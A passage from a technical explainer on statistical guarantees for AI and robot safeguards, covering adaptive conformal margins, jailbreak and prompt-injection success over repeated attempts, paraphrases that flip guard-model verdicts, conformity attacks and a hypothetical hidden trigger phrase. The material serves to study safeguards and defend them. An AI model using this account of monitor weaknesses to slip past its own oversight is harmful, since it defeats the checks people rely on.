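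$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \text{error}_t).$$

Since the left-hand side is bounded, the sum is too, and rearranging gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{error}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\} + \eta}{T\eta}.$$

For η = 0.01, an initial level of 0.05 and 10,000 steps, the right-hand side is 0.96/100, so the average error rate is within 0.96 percentage points of the target. After 1,000 steps, it is only guaranteed to be within 9.6 percentage points.

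The bound holds for every sequence of data, including one the safeguard's own actions produce. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, aiming to predict a range that would contain the next day's volatility 90% of the time. During the 2008 financial crisis, the version without updates failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version stayed close to 90%.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. The method can meet it even with a useless model. Suppose the model's error exceeds every finite margin. The method then uses an infinite margin for 19 steps and a finite one for the next step, and repeats this cycle, so the method's error rate is exactly 5%.

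The errors can also come in a burst. If the robot drives over easy ground for 1,900 steps without an error, the working level rises from 0.05 to 1 and the margin shrinks to almost nothing. If the ground then becomes difficult, the robot can make 106 errors in a row before the level falls below zero. The error rate over all 2,006 steps is still 5.3%, close to the target. A larger step size shortens the burst but makes the margin vary more.

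Still, the method can help a lot where a fixed margin is wrong. Kushwaha and Biron used a similar update while training the walking robots. The trained Walker broke its speed limit on 2.4% of steps with the updated margin, compared with 31.9% with a fixed one. HalfCheetah's rate was practically zero with the updated margin, compared with 72.3%. They froze the margin after training because their test doesn't cover a margin that keeps changing.

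### Adjusting the actions directly

A wide margin is wasteful if the uncertainty it covers has no effect on what the robot should do. A robot may predict badly where a distant pedestrian is going, for example, without being in any danger. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore apply the update to the robot's caution itself. Let $\lambda_t$ be a setting that makes the robot bolder as it increases, $\ell_t$ the loss from its latest action, between 0 and 1, and ε the average loss the designer will tolerate. The rule is

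$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\varepsilon - \ell_t).$$

The theorem needs one assumption, which Lekeufack and colleagues call "eventually safe". There must be a setting $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ such that the average loss is at most ε over any $K$ steps on which the robot is at least that cautious. The designer has to know from the application that such a setting exists. The average loss after $t \ge K$ steps is then at most

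$$\varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}.$$

With η = 0.01, $K = 10$ and a starting setting 1 above the safe one, the extra term is 1.1 percentage points after 10,000 steps. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) uses the same rule and assumption with barrier functions, for robots that have to avoid one another.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a busy junction, where pedestrians followed paths taken from a real video. The robot adjusted how strongly it avoided people, aiming to stay at least 2 metres from the nearest person on average. At the three highest step sizes, it reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. When it instead used adaptive conformal inference to draw regions around the predicted paths, it took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every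 step size tested. One reason was that these regions sometimes grew so large that the robot had to stand still, and pedestrians walked into it.

At the lowest step size, the new method adapted too slowly and the robot collided as well. Even in the safe runs, the robot came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of someone, because the target applied only to the average distance. The comparison used one scene, with one start and one goal, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often the method is safe.

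### A filter that checks its own estimates

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to filters that work from camera images. It starts from a reachability filter that, like ReGuard, switches to a learned fallback policy when a neural network's estimate of safety falls below a fixed threshold. The new filter, ACoFi, compares each estimate with a revised one after the next image, and raises the threshold if the first estimates keep turning out too optimistic.

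In a driving task with obstacles, each run lasted 1,000 steps. The table gives averages over 25 runs. A step counts as unsafe if the network's estimate is below zero.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, target error rate 50% | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, target error rate 10% | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

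ACoFi had far fewer unsafe steps than the fixed threshold and used the fallback only a little more. Both filters reduced the number of goals reached by about 80% or more. In a simpler driving task with random disturbances to speed and steering, unsafe steps per run fell from 3.4 to 2.4.

However, the network's output both controls the filter and determines which steps count as unsafe. The paper doesn't report how many times the robots hit an obstacle in either task. The theorem has the same limitation, because it bounds how often the network's later estimate falls short of its earlier one. If the network fails to detect an obstacle in both images, ACoFi records no error. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee "soft" and say that it doesn't certify the fallback policy as safe.

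### A monitor with real feedback

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) gives its monitor the true positions of a simulated car and all obstacles. The monitor predicts the car's path over the next five steps and the smallest clearance along it, then subtracts a margin from that clearance. If the result is negative, it raises an alarm. Five steps later, it can compare the predicted clearance with the true one and update the margin.

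The researchers tested conditions that were not part of the car controller's training. In a hallway, the car lost some of the laser beams it used to measure distance, or the measurements became noisy. On a race track, there were up to five other cars instead of one. The researchers estimated that the distribution shift was more than 10% in total variation distance in every setting, which is too large for robust conformal prediction at their target error rate of 10%.

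They also saved cases that the monitor had predicted badly and trained extra prediction models on them. In each table cell, the first number is the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted, and the second is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Condition | Ordinary conformal margin | Adaptive margin | Adaptive margin and extra models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser beams missing | 56% / 85% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
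| Noisy laser measurements | 90% / 79% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
| Five other cars | 90% / 67% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

With five beams missing, the adaptive margin missed 44% of violations, no better than the ordinary one. Its error rate still stayed within the theoretical bounds, which is possible because the bounds apply to the average over all steps, and only a few steps come before a violation. Retraining the prediction model did help in this condition. In the other two conditions, the adaptive margin caught more violations but raised more false alarms.

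In runs where the monitor predicted no violation, the share of cars that were actually safe stayed above its bound on average but dropped suddenly at difficult parts of the course, such as sharp corners.

### Where the long-run guarantee breaks down

All these updates depend on finding out soon after each decision whether it was an error. In robotics the delay is usually short, but it matters when a controller plans ahead. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines an adaptive margin with a barrier condition over several future steps. The outcomes of those steps aren't known yet, so the method has to update from earlier predictions.

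A request classifier may never get this feedback, which WATCH also needs. If the classifier refuses a request, nobody sees what the answer would have led to. If an update counted unreported misses as successes, each miss would raise the working level, and therefore the threshold, so the safeguard would become more permissive while it was failing.

Rare harm is a problem even with perfect labels. At the earlier rate of one harmful request in 100,000, a safeguard that updates only on harmful requests gets 100 updates from ten million requests. With η = 0.01 and an initial level of 0.05, the bound guarantees only that the miss rate is within 96 percentage points of its target. Raising η to 0.5 reduces this to 2.9 points, but a single miss can then push the working level from 0.05 to −0.425. The safeguard would then have to block everything until 17 more harmful requests arrived, which would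 take about 1.7 million requests.

Updating on every request doesn't help. Harmful requests that get through can never exceed 0.001% of all traffic, so with a target of 5% the working level would keep rising until the safeguard blocked nothing.

A long-run average also lets later successes make up for earlier failures. This is reasonable in another of Lekeufack and colleagues' examples, where a factory robot adjusts the speed of a conveyor belt to keep failed grasps below 5%. A failed grasp does little harm, and the robot can try the next item. But 19 safe steps can't offset a collision with a pedestrian or an answer that helps someone build a weapon. An adaptive margin is easier to justify when an error is only a near miss, such as when a robot uses more clearance than planned but still has some left.

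## What does a margin guarantee against an adaptive attacker?

A calibrated miss rate is an average over harmful requests from some fixed process. An adaptive attacker chooses inputs in response to how the safeguard behaves, so those inputs no longer come from that process. The attacker also needs to succeed only once. If a monitor always gives the same text the same score, a request that gets through once will get through every time, however low the average miss rate is.

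### Three hundred attempts

Suppose a safeguard misses 1% of harmful requests and an attacker makes $N$ independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^N,$$

which is 95% for $N = 300$. The same calculation gave the 299 clean samples that a developer needs for 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 1%.

To keep the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts at 1%, the developer would need a miss rate of about 0.0034% per attempt. Even a marginal guarantee at that level requires about 30,000 harmful calibration requests.

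Real attempts aren't independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, notes that near-duplicates, independent variations and adaptive attacks produce different success rates over many attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces test results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The last column shows what independent attempts would give.

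| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Prediction for 15 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

All three models did better than the formula predicts, probably because some targets are much harder to attack than others. If every harmful request gets through 1% of the time, an attacker who tries any one of them 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The average success rate is also 1% if 1% of requests always get through and the rest never do, but then repetition doesn't help.

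Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between. They assume that the success probability varies between requests according to a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which has an average of $a/(a+b)$. For large $N$, the share of requests that get through at least once is then approximately

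$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a},$$

where Γ is the gamma function. The share that never gets through shrinks as a power of $N$, which is much slower than the exponential decline for independent attempts. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 49.5$, the average is again 1%, and the exact version of the formula gives 62% after 300 attempts instead of 95%.

The researchers used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The paper gives the average error as 1.66 percentage points in one place and 1.25 in another, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They found that one attack succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but more often by the fifteenth, so a single-attempt rate may not show which attack is more dangerous.

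This model still assumes that each attempt at a request has the same chance of success. An adaptive attacker can learn from refusals, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. The attacker can also reuse a successful method on other requests or share it with other people. This is why Anthropic counted reusable vulnerabilities when it tested its Constitutional Classifiers.

### Limiting the number of attempts

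A developer can also limit the number of attempts an attacker gets. Suppose a service closes an account after five blocked requests, and an attacker can open only three accounts. With a miss rate of 1% and independent attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls from 95% to 14%.

The rule also affects legitimate users. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 10,000 harmless requests can expect five false alarms, enough to lose the account. A limit per person also doesn't restrict the total number of attempts. Twenty attackers with 15 attempts each have 300 between them, and the first to succeed can tell the others.

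*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) suggests measuring a safeguard by how much time an attacker needs to get past it. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer pays testers to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests and records how many answers each tester has obtained after a given time. Real bans would interrupt the test, so the system shows testers a notice when it would have banned them. It then adds to their recorded time the time they would have needed to regain access, which a separate test estimates. Finally, the developer estimates how many people would be willing to spend that long.

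The estimate can become outdated when attackers discover something new. The developer therefore keeps testing after release, and fixes the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk exceeds its limit. The argument also assumes that the testers are, on average, at least as capable as the attackers. The attackers in the example are individuals with little expertise and less than $30,000, so the example doesn't cover a well-funded organisation.

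### A guarantee for every small change

Conformal prediction can give a guarantee against attackers if they can change an input only by a limited amount. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea for image classifiers. For a safeguard, the guarantee assumes that a harmful request is initially exchangeable with the calibration set and that the attacker can then replace it with any version within a distance $r$.

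Suppose such a change cannot lower the monitor's score by more than $M$. The developer calculates the ordinary conformal threshold $t$ from unaltered requests, then lowers it to $t - M$. If an altered request scores below $t - M$, the original must have scored below $t$, which happens with probability at most α. The marginal guarantee therefore holds for every attack that stays within the distance, including those not yet invented.

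Repeated attempts don't weaken this guarantee, because if the original request scores at least $t$, the safeguard catches every version of it within the distance, whether the attacker tries one or 300. With α = 1%, on average over calibration sets, at most 1% of requests have any version within the distance that gets through.

The difficult part is finding $M$, because a tiny change to the input can alter a neural network's output a lot. Gendler and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which averages the score over many copies of the input with random noise added. If the original score $s$ lies between 0 and 1, the smoothed score is

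$$\tilde s(x) = \Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[s(x+v)]\big),$$

where $v$ is normal noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A change of size $r$ can move the smoothed score by at most $r/\sigma$, so $M = r/\sigma$.

For example, a threshold at an average score of 0.8 has to drop to 0.63 if the attacker can move the input by half of σ, and to 0.44 if the attacker can move it by σ. More noise makes the margin smaller, but also makes it harder for the monitor to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

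In a test with 90% target coverage, attacks reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to about 30%. The robust version reached the target with slightly larger sets of possible labels. Its theorem assumes an exact average over the noise, but the experiments used a finite number of noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues left a bound on the resulting error to future work.

### Cheaper versions

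Later methods reduce the computation spent on these noisy copies. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks designed to limit how quickly the output can change as the input changes. It also bounds how much coverage an unadjusted threshold can lose under attack, for all sizes of input change at once. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input. Its guarantee holds on average over the noise, which must be new each time because an attacker who knows the noise can defeat the method.

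A robustness certificate shows that no change to an input within a given distance can alter a classifier's decision. Smoothing can provide such certificates, but takes about 2,000 runs of the model per input. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate with a faster test, calibrated so that on average it wrongly approves at most 5% of inputs. For one image classifier, the full certificate covered 70% of images and the faster test approved 56%. At most 2.3% of all images passed the faster test even though an attack could have changed the decision. The number of model runs per image fell from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 were for choosing the label.

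With a single noisy copy, repeated attempts matter again, because the same altered input gets new noise and another chance to pass each time an attacker submits it. A 1% guarantee then applies to each attempt separately.

All these methods assume that the attacker doesn't choose the original input, as Zargarbashi and colleagues state explicitly. This assumption is reasonable when someone tampers with a random image on its way to a classifier. But someone who wants help with a weapon chooses both the question and its wording. Like other conformal guarantees, these hold only on average, so the monitor may miss nearly all requests of some kinds, and the attacker can choose to send only those.

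### Calibrating with attacked examples

Another approach is to run an attack on the calibration set before computing the threshold, as Qian and Xing (2025) did with images in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*. If the deployed system then faces the same attack at the same strength, the altered calibration cases are exchangeable with the new ones, so the usual guarantee holds again.

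The strength of a future attack is usually unknown, so the paper also studies what happens when the attacks in calibration and deployment differ in strength. Stronger attacks during calibration led to higher coverage in deployment. With a target of 90%, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of attack strengths around the one used for calibration. Calibrating against a stronger attack shifts this range toward stronger attacks, so against weak attacks, coverage can be higher and the sets of possible labels larger than necessary. In theory, the width of the range stays the same, but the paper reports that it grew in the experiments.

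The experiments covered only images and used the same simple kind of attack for calibration and testing. A stronger attack may lower the scores further without changing the input more. The guarantee from robust conformal prediction still holds against such an attack if its changes stay within the stated distance, but calibrating on attacked examples gives no such guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on how the method measures distance. Qian and Xing report that the method of Gendler and colleagues lost its target coverage in a preliminary test where the attack could change each colour value of an image by up to 8/255. Each change is hard to see, but changing all 3,072 values in a small image by that much gives a straight-line distance of 1.74, and the method's guarantee covers only straight-line distances up to the chosen $r$.

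For a request classifier, the equivalent is to calibrate on attacks from paid testers, as many developers already do. The threshold then covers new attacks that resemble the testers' attacks. But attackers choose their attacks after the developer has set the threshold, so they can use ones that don't resemble the testers'.

### Does any distance capture rewording?

For text, the size of an attack is usually measured by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the attacker changes. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a certificate for language models in these terms. In the paper's tests on Llama 3, the defence reduced the success rate of one class of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

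Such certificates hold for only a few edits. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a classifier that sorts news articles by topic. The full certificate covered 98.5% of articles with no edits allowed, 61.8% with up to three and 14.6% with up to five. Only 4.5% of articles passed the test that needs less compute at five insertions. A paraphrase of one sentence can easily change more than five tokens.

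In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found that many monitors without a certificate handle paraphrases poorly. They tested six openly available guard models, which judge whether an AI's answer is safe. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

The researchers had a small language model paraphrase many answers and counted how often at least one paraphrase reversed a guard model's verdict. This happened for 36% to 75% of the answers the guard model had confidently called unsafe, depending on the guard model, and for less than 1% of those it had confidently called safe. The paraphrases weren't designed to mislead the guard model. However, the same language model wrote them and checked that they kept the original meaning, so some may have changed it enough to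 justify the reversal.

Training the guard models to score paraphrases alike reduced the average reversal rate by between 45% and 81%. The benefit carried over only partly to writing styles absent from the training. For Llama Guard 3, the reversal rate fell from 58% to 37% among confidently unsafe answers but rose from 6.5% to 10% among confidently safe ones.

A developer could instead measure distance between embeddings, since a model can learn to give texts with the same meaning nearby embeddings. A guarantee would then need an $r$ large enough to include every rewording, and the largest distance in a sample of paraphrases is only a lower bound on that $r$. A large $r$ would also include many requests with a different meaning, so the margin could make the safeguard block many harmless ones. None of these papers offers a distance known to include all rewordings.

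### Wrong answers from other agents

An attacker may be able to lower coverage without changing the question. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) tested four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The researchers calibrated sets of plausible answers while the models worked alone, with a target coverage of 90%. When the models saw other agents all give the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 74%. Coverage was about 94% when the other agents disagreed or were all correct.

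Hu and Su also combined the four models into one predictor by averaging their probabilities. Its overall coverage fell from 90% to 76%, but on a vulnerable tenth of the questions it fell from 87% to 47%. The paper calls the 76% reassuring, although the target was 90%. Another result shows more clearly how an average can hide an attack. When the wrong answers accompanied only a chosen tenth of the questions, coverage on those questions fell by about 40 percentage points, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

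The usual fixes don't work well here. Reweighting has no effect because the questions are the same as before, so every weight is 1. Treating the other agents' messages as part of the input doesn't help because the attacker can change them at any time, so there is no fixed distribution to estimate. Calibrating each model separately left three of the four between 61% and 74%.

The researchers also tested a safeguard that lets the system act alone when only one answer is plausible and otherwise asks a person. When the other agents had changed the combined predictor's answer from right to wrong, the system acted alone on the wrong answer in 12% of cases. For a single larger model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 71%.

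Calibrating on questions that included wrong answers from other agents restored overall coverage to 90% and raised it to 84% in the vulnerable group. But the system then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the attack. This calibration also requires the developer to know in advance what kind of pressure the system will face. The study used exam-style questions rather than danger scores, but a monitor that reads messages from several agents could have the same weakness.

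### Ten guardrails and new prompts

A safeguard's measured accuracy can be misleading even when nobody has adapted attacks to that safeguard. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points, but its accuracy on the public prompts was only 56.2%.

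About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so the accuracy figures mix false alarms and misses in different proportions. That doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because the paper's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones. The new set's margin of error, about 8 percentage points, is also far too small to explain it.

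Young's result shows that a threshold calibrated on public prompts could miss about 10% of attacks in testing and 65% or more of attacks of another kind. It doesn't show how often real attacks get through, because Young wrote the new prompts for the study and may have favoured types that were likely to succeed. Young also suggests that some guardrails may have seen the public prompts in training, but notes that the data can't prove this.

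### Certifying part of a classifier

Tests can only show how a guardrail handles attacks that someone has tried. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for a mathematical proof that a classifier catches everything in a region. They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect toxic text. Each one turns a text into a vector $x$ of internal activations. Its last layer then computes a score that is an increasing function of $w \cdot x + b$, where the weights $w$ and the number $b$ are fixed after training.

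The researchers collected the vectors of 10,000 texts labelled toxic and enclosed them in one or more boxes. If coordinate $i$ of a box runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the smallest possible sum in the box is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b.$$

If the score at this point is above the threshold, the last layer catches every vector in the box. Checking this takes one exact calculation.

No classifier passed, whether the researchers used one box or several. A box can contain many points that no real text would produce, so a low score somewhere inside it may be harmless. Kezins and colleagues reply that some of the toxic texts themselves scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. These scores confirm that the classifiers miss toxic text, but running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts would have shown this without a proof.

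The paper also fits a mixture of normal distributions to the toxic vectors and calculates what share of it lies above the threshold. With thresholds that balanced the two kinds of error, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but also raised false alarms on 100 harmless test texts from 6 to 59. These percentages apply to random draws from the fitted distribution, whereas an attacker can search for the part below the threshold.

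Most of what an attacker can influence lies outside the analysis. The proof covers only the last layer, not the much larger network that turns text into a vector. The regions are also based only on the sampled kinds of toxic text, which exclude requests about weapons, privacy violations or self-harm. For Llama, a single box contained the vectors of only 23% of held-out toxic texts, so even a successful proof for that box would not have applied to the other 77%.

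## Can finite data bound very rare failures?

Some failures are so serious that even one in a million is too many. By the zero-failure formula from robust control, it takes about $3/\alpha$ independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most $\alpha$. For a rate of one in a million, that is about 3 million trials, or 4.7 million if the test plan allows for one failure. For one in a billion, both numbers are a thousand times larger.

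### The limits of testing

In commercial aviation, no aircraft of a given type should suffer a catastrophic system failure during the type's whole operating life. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the required failure rate at about one in a billion per hour. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that testing can't establish a rate that low for software.

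If a system has run for $n$ hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another $n$ hours without failing is about 50%. The exact figure is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$ if every hourly failure probability was equally likely beforehand. A 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take more than a century.

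Regulators certify aircraft anyway, because engineers also examine the design. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two kinds of evidence. Suppose that after examining the design, the engineers put the probability that it contains no dangerous fault at $c$. If there is a fault, let $x$ be the probability that the system survives $n$ hours of testing anyway. At a constant failure rate, the probability that a system which has passed the test will survive another $10n$ hours is

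$$\frac{c + (1-c)\,x^{11}}{c + (1-c)\,x}.$$

The engineers don't know $x$, so they assume the worst value. For $c$ = 95%, the result is still at least 96%, which fits Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that, with such a $c$, $n$ hours without failure make another $10n$ hours without failure likely. For $c$ = 50%, the result can be as low as 60%.

Most of this confidence comes from the design review. With $c$ = 95%, the probability that the system never fails is at least 95% before any testing. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to understand AI systems well enough to justify such confidence, because the systems' behaviour comes from training and their inner workings are opaque. Developers can use this shortcut only if they can justify a high $c$.

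The same rule lets engineers build confidence in stages. If a new system will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to start, and the first year's record then supports running it for a second. This assumes that later years resemble earlier ones, so a software update or a change in how the system is used can invalidate the record.

For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simpler runtime checks around the system, so that the system's safety depends less on the AI. An AI pilot may be impossible to certify, but a conventional navigation system, which engineers can examine in the usual way, can check that the aircraft stays inside a permitted area and take over if it doesn't. Simple checks are harder to build for a self-driving car, whose safeguard may need a neural network to recognise pedestrians. They are also harder to build for a language model, because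 no simple program recognises every dangerous request.

Another option is to combine different checks. If two checks each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But if the second check fails in 1% of the cases where the first fails, the joint rate is one in a million, a hundred times higher. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence, and little reason to expect it, because some situations are hard for any system. In one accident in San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi. Different checks trained on different data could all fail in such a case.

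### How often harm occurs and how often the monitor misses it

The rate at which a safeguard lets harm through is the rate of harmful requests multiplied by the fraction the monitor misses. Suppose one request in 10 million could lead to a catastrophe, the monitor misses 1% of these, and a service receives a billion requests a day. The service then gets 100 such requests a day, and the monitor misses one of them on average. To reduce this to one a year, the miss rate would have to fall to about 0.0027%. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test the monitor on about 110,000 harmful requests and have it catch every one.

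Estimating the two rates separately takes much less data than testing their product. Showing directly that harm gets through at most once in a billion requests takes 3 billion random requests with correct labels. The developer could instead bound each rate. If the monitor catches all 368 harmful requests in a test, the developer can conclude that it misses at most 1% of harmful requests. If none of 37 million random requests is harmful, the developer can conclude that at most one request in 10 million is harmful. Each bound holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95%. But if the true frequency is one in 10 million, a sample of 37 million will usually contain a few harmful requests, and the developer would then need a larger sample or a looser bound.

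Reviewers can't save work by reading only the requests that the monitor flags. In the example, they would find the 99 catastrophic requests it caught and never see the one it missed.

Real catastrophic requests are too rare to supply 368 test cases easily, so developers use ones written by paid testers or language models. The developer decides how many of these synthetic requests to produce, so they can't be used to estimate how often real ones occur. They can show the miss rate only if the monitor scores the same share of synthetic and real catastrophic requests below the threshold. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of the synthetic requests, but 2% of real ones are of a kind that nobody thought to write, and it misses all of those and 1% of the rest. Its true miss rate is then 2.98%, and about three catastrophic requests get through each day instead of one.

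### Extrapolating from the worst requests

Extreme value theory uses the largest observations in a sample to estimate how large even rarer ones will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied it to harmful answers. A language model usually generates its answers partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. A request's elicitation probability, $p$, is the probability that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Knowing $p$ gives the developer more information than seeing a single refusal.

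The method converts each elicitation probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$. It then assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score follows a straight line:

$$\ln \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the sample. The worst of $n$ requests should score roughly $-(\ln n + b)/a$, the point where the share of requests scoring higher is $1/n$.

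For example, suppose the worst 1% of requests have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$ and the worst 0.1% have at least $10^{-4}$. Going from one in a hundred to one in a thousand shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, each further factor of ten shrinks it by a third of its current value. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%.

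The researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

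The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests also used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a single run of the model can compute it. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted when the worst elicitation probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

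The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the sample, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase. The tests also assumed no distribution shift and no adaptive attackers.

The straight line might fail if the model has a hidden trigger. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model comply. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of including one with the phrase. Without one, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary requests, and the fitted line contains no information about the trigger. A service with a billion requests a day would receive 10,000 that contain the phrase. The same problem would arise if a developer fitted a line to a monitor's lowest scores on harmful requests.

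### Sampling from a less safe model

To use these forecasts, the developer needs each request's elicitation probability, which takes many answers to estimate when it is small. At a probability of $10^{-4}$, a sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by drawing answers from a different model that gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the difference between the models.

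Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build the unsafe model from the original by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes refusals less likely. They draw $k$ answers $x_i$ from it and estimate the original model's probability of harm as

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

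where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if an automated judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 250 of 500 answers are harmful, and the unsafe model was 5,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of them. Each then counts as 1/5,000 of an answer, and the estimate is $250/(500 \times 5{,}000) = 10^{-4}$.

The researchers tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% when 10,000 answers were sampled per request. Importance sampling gave similar estimates to ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

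It also made testing many wordings practical. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to mislead the target model. Rewording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated probability of harm rose from about one in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording. Measuring one wording therefore shows little about the risk from a question that users can phrase in many ways.

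The researchers then used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they describe a random split, which would usually put rewordings of the same question in both parts. That makes the task easier than predicting the risk from new questions.

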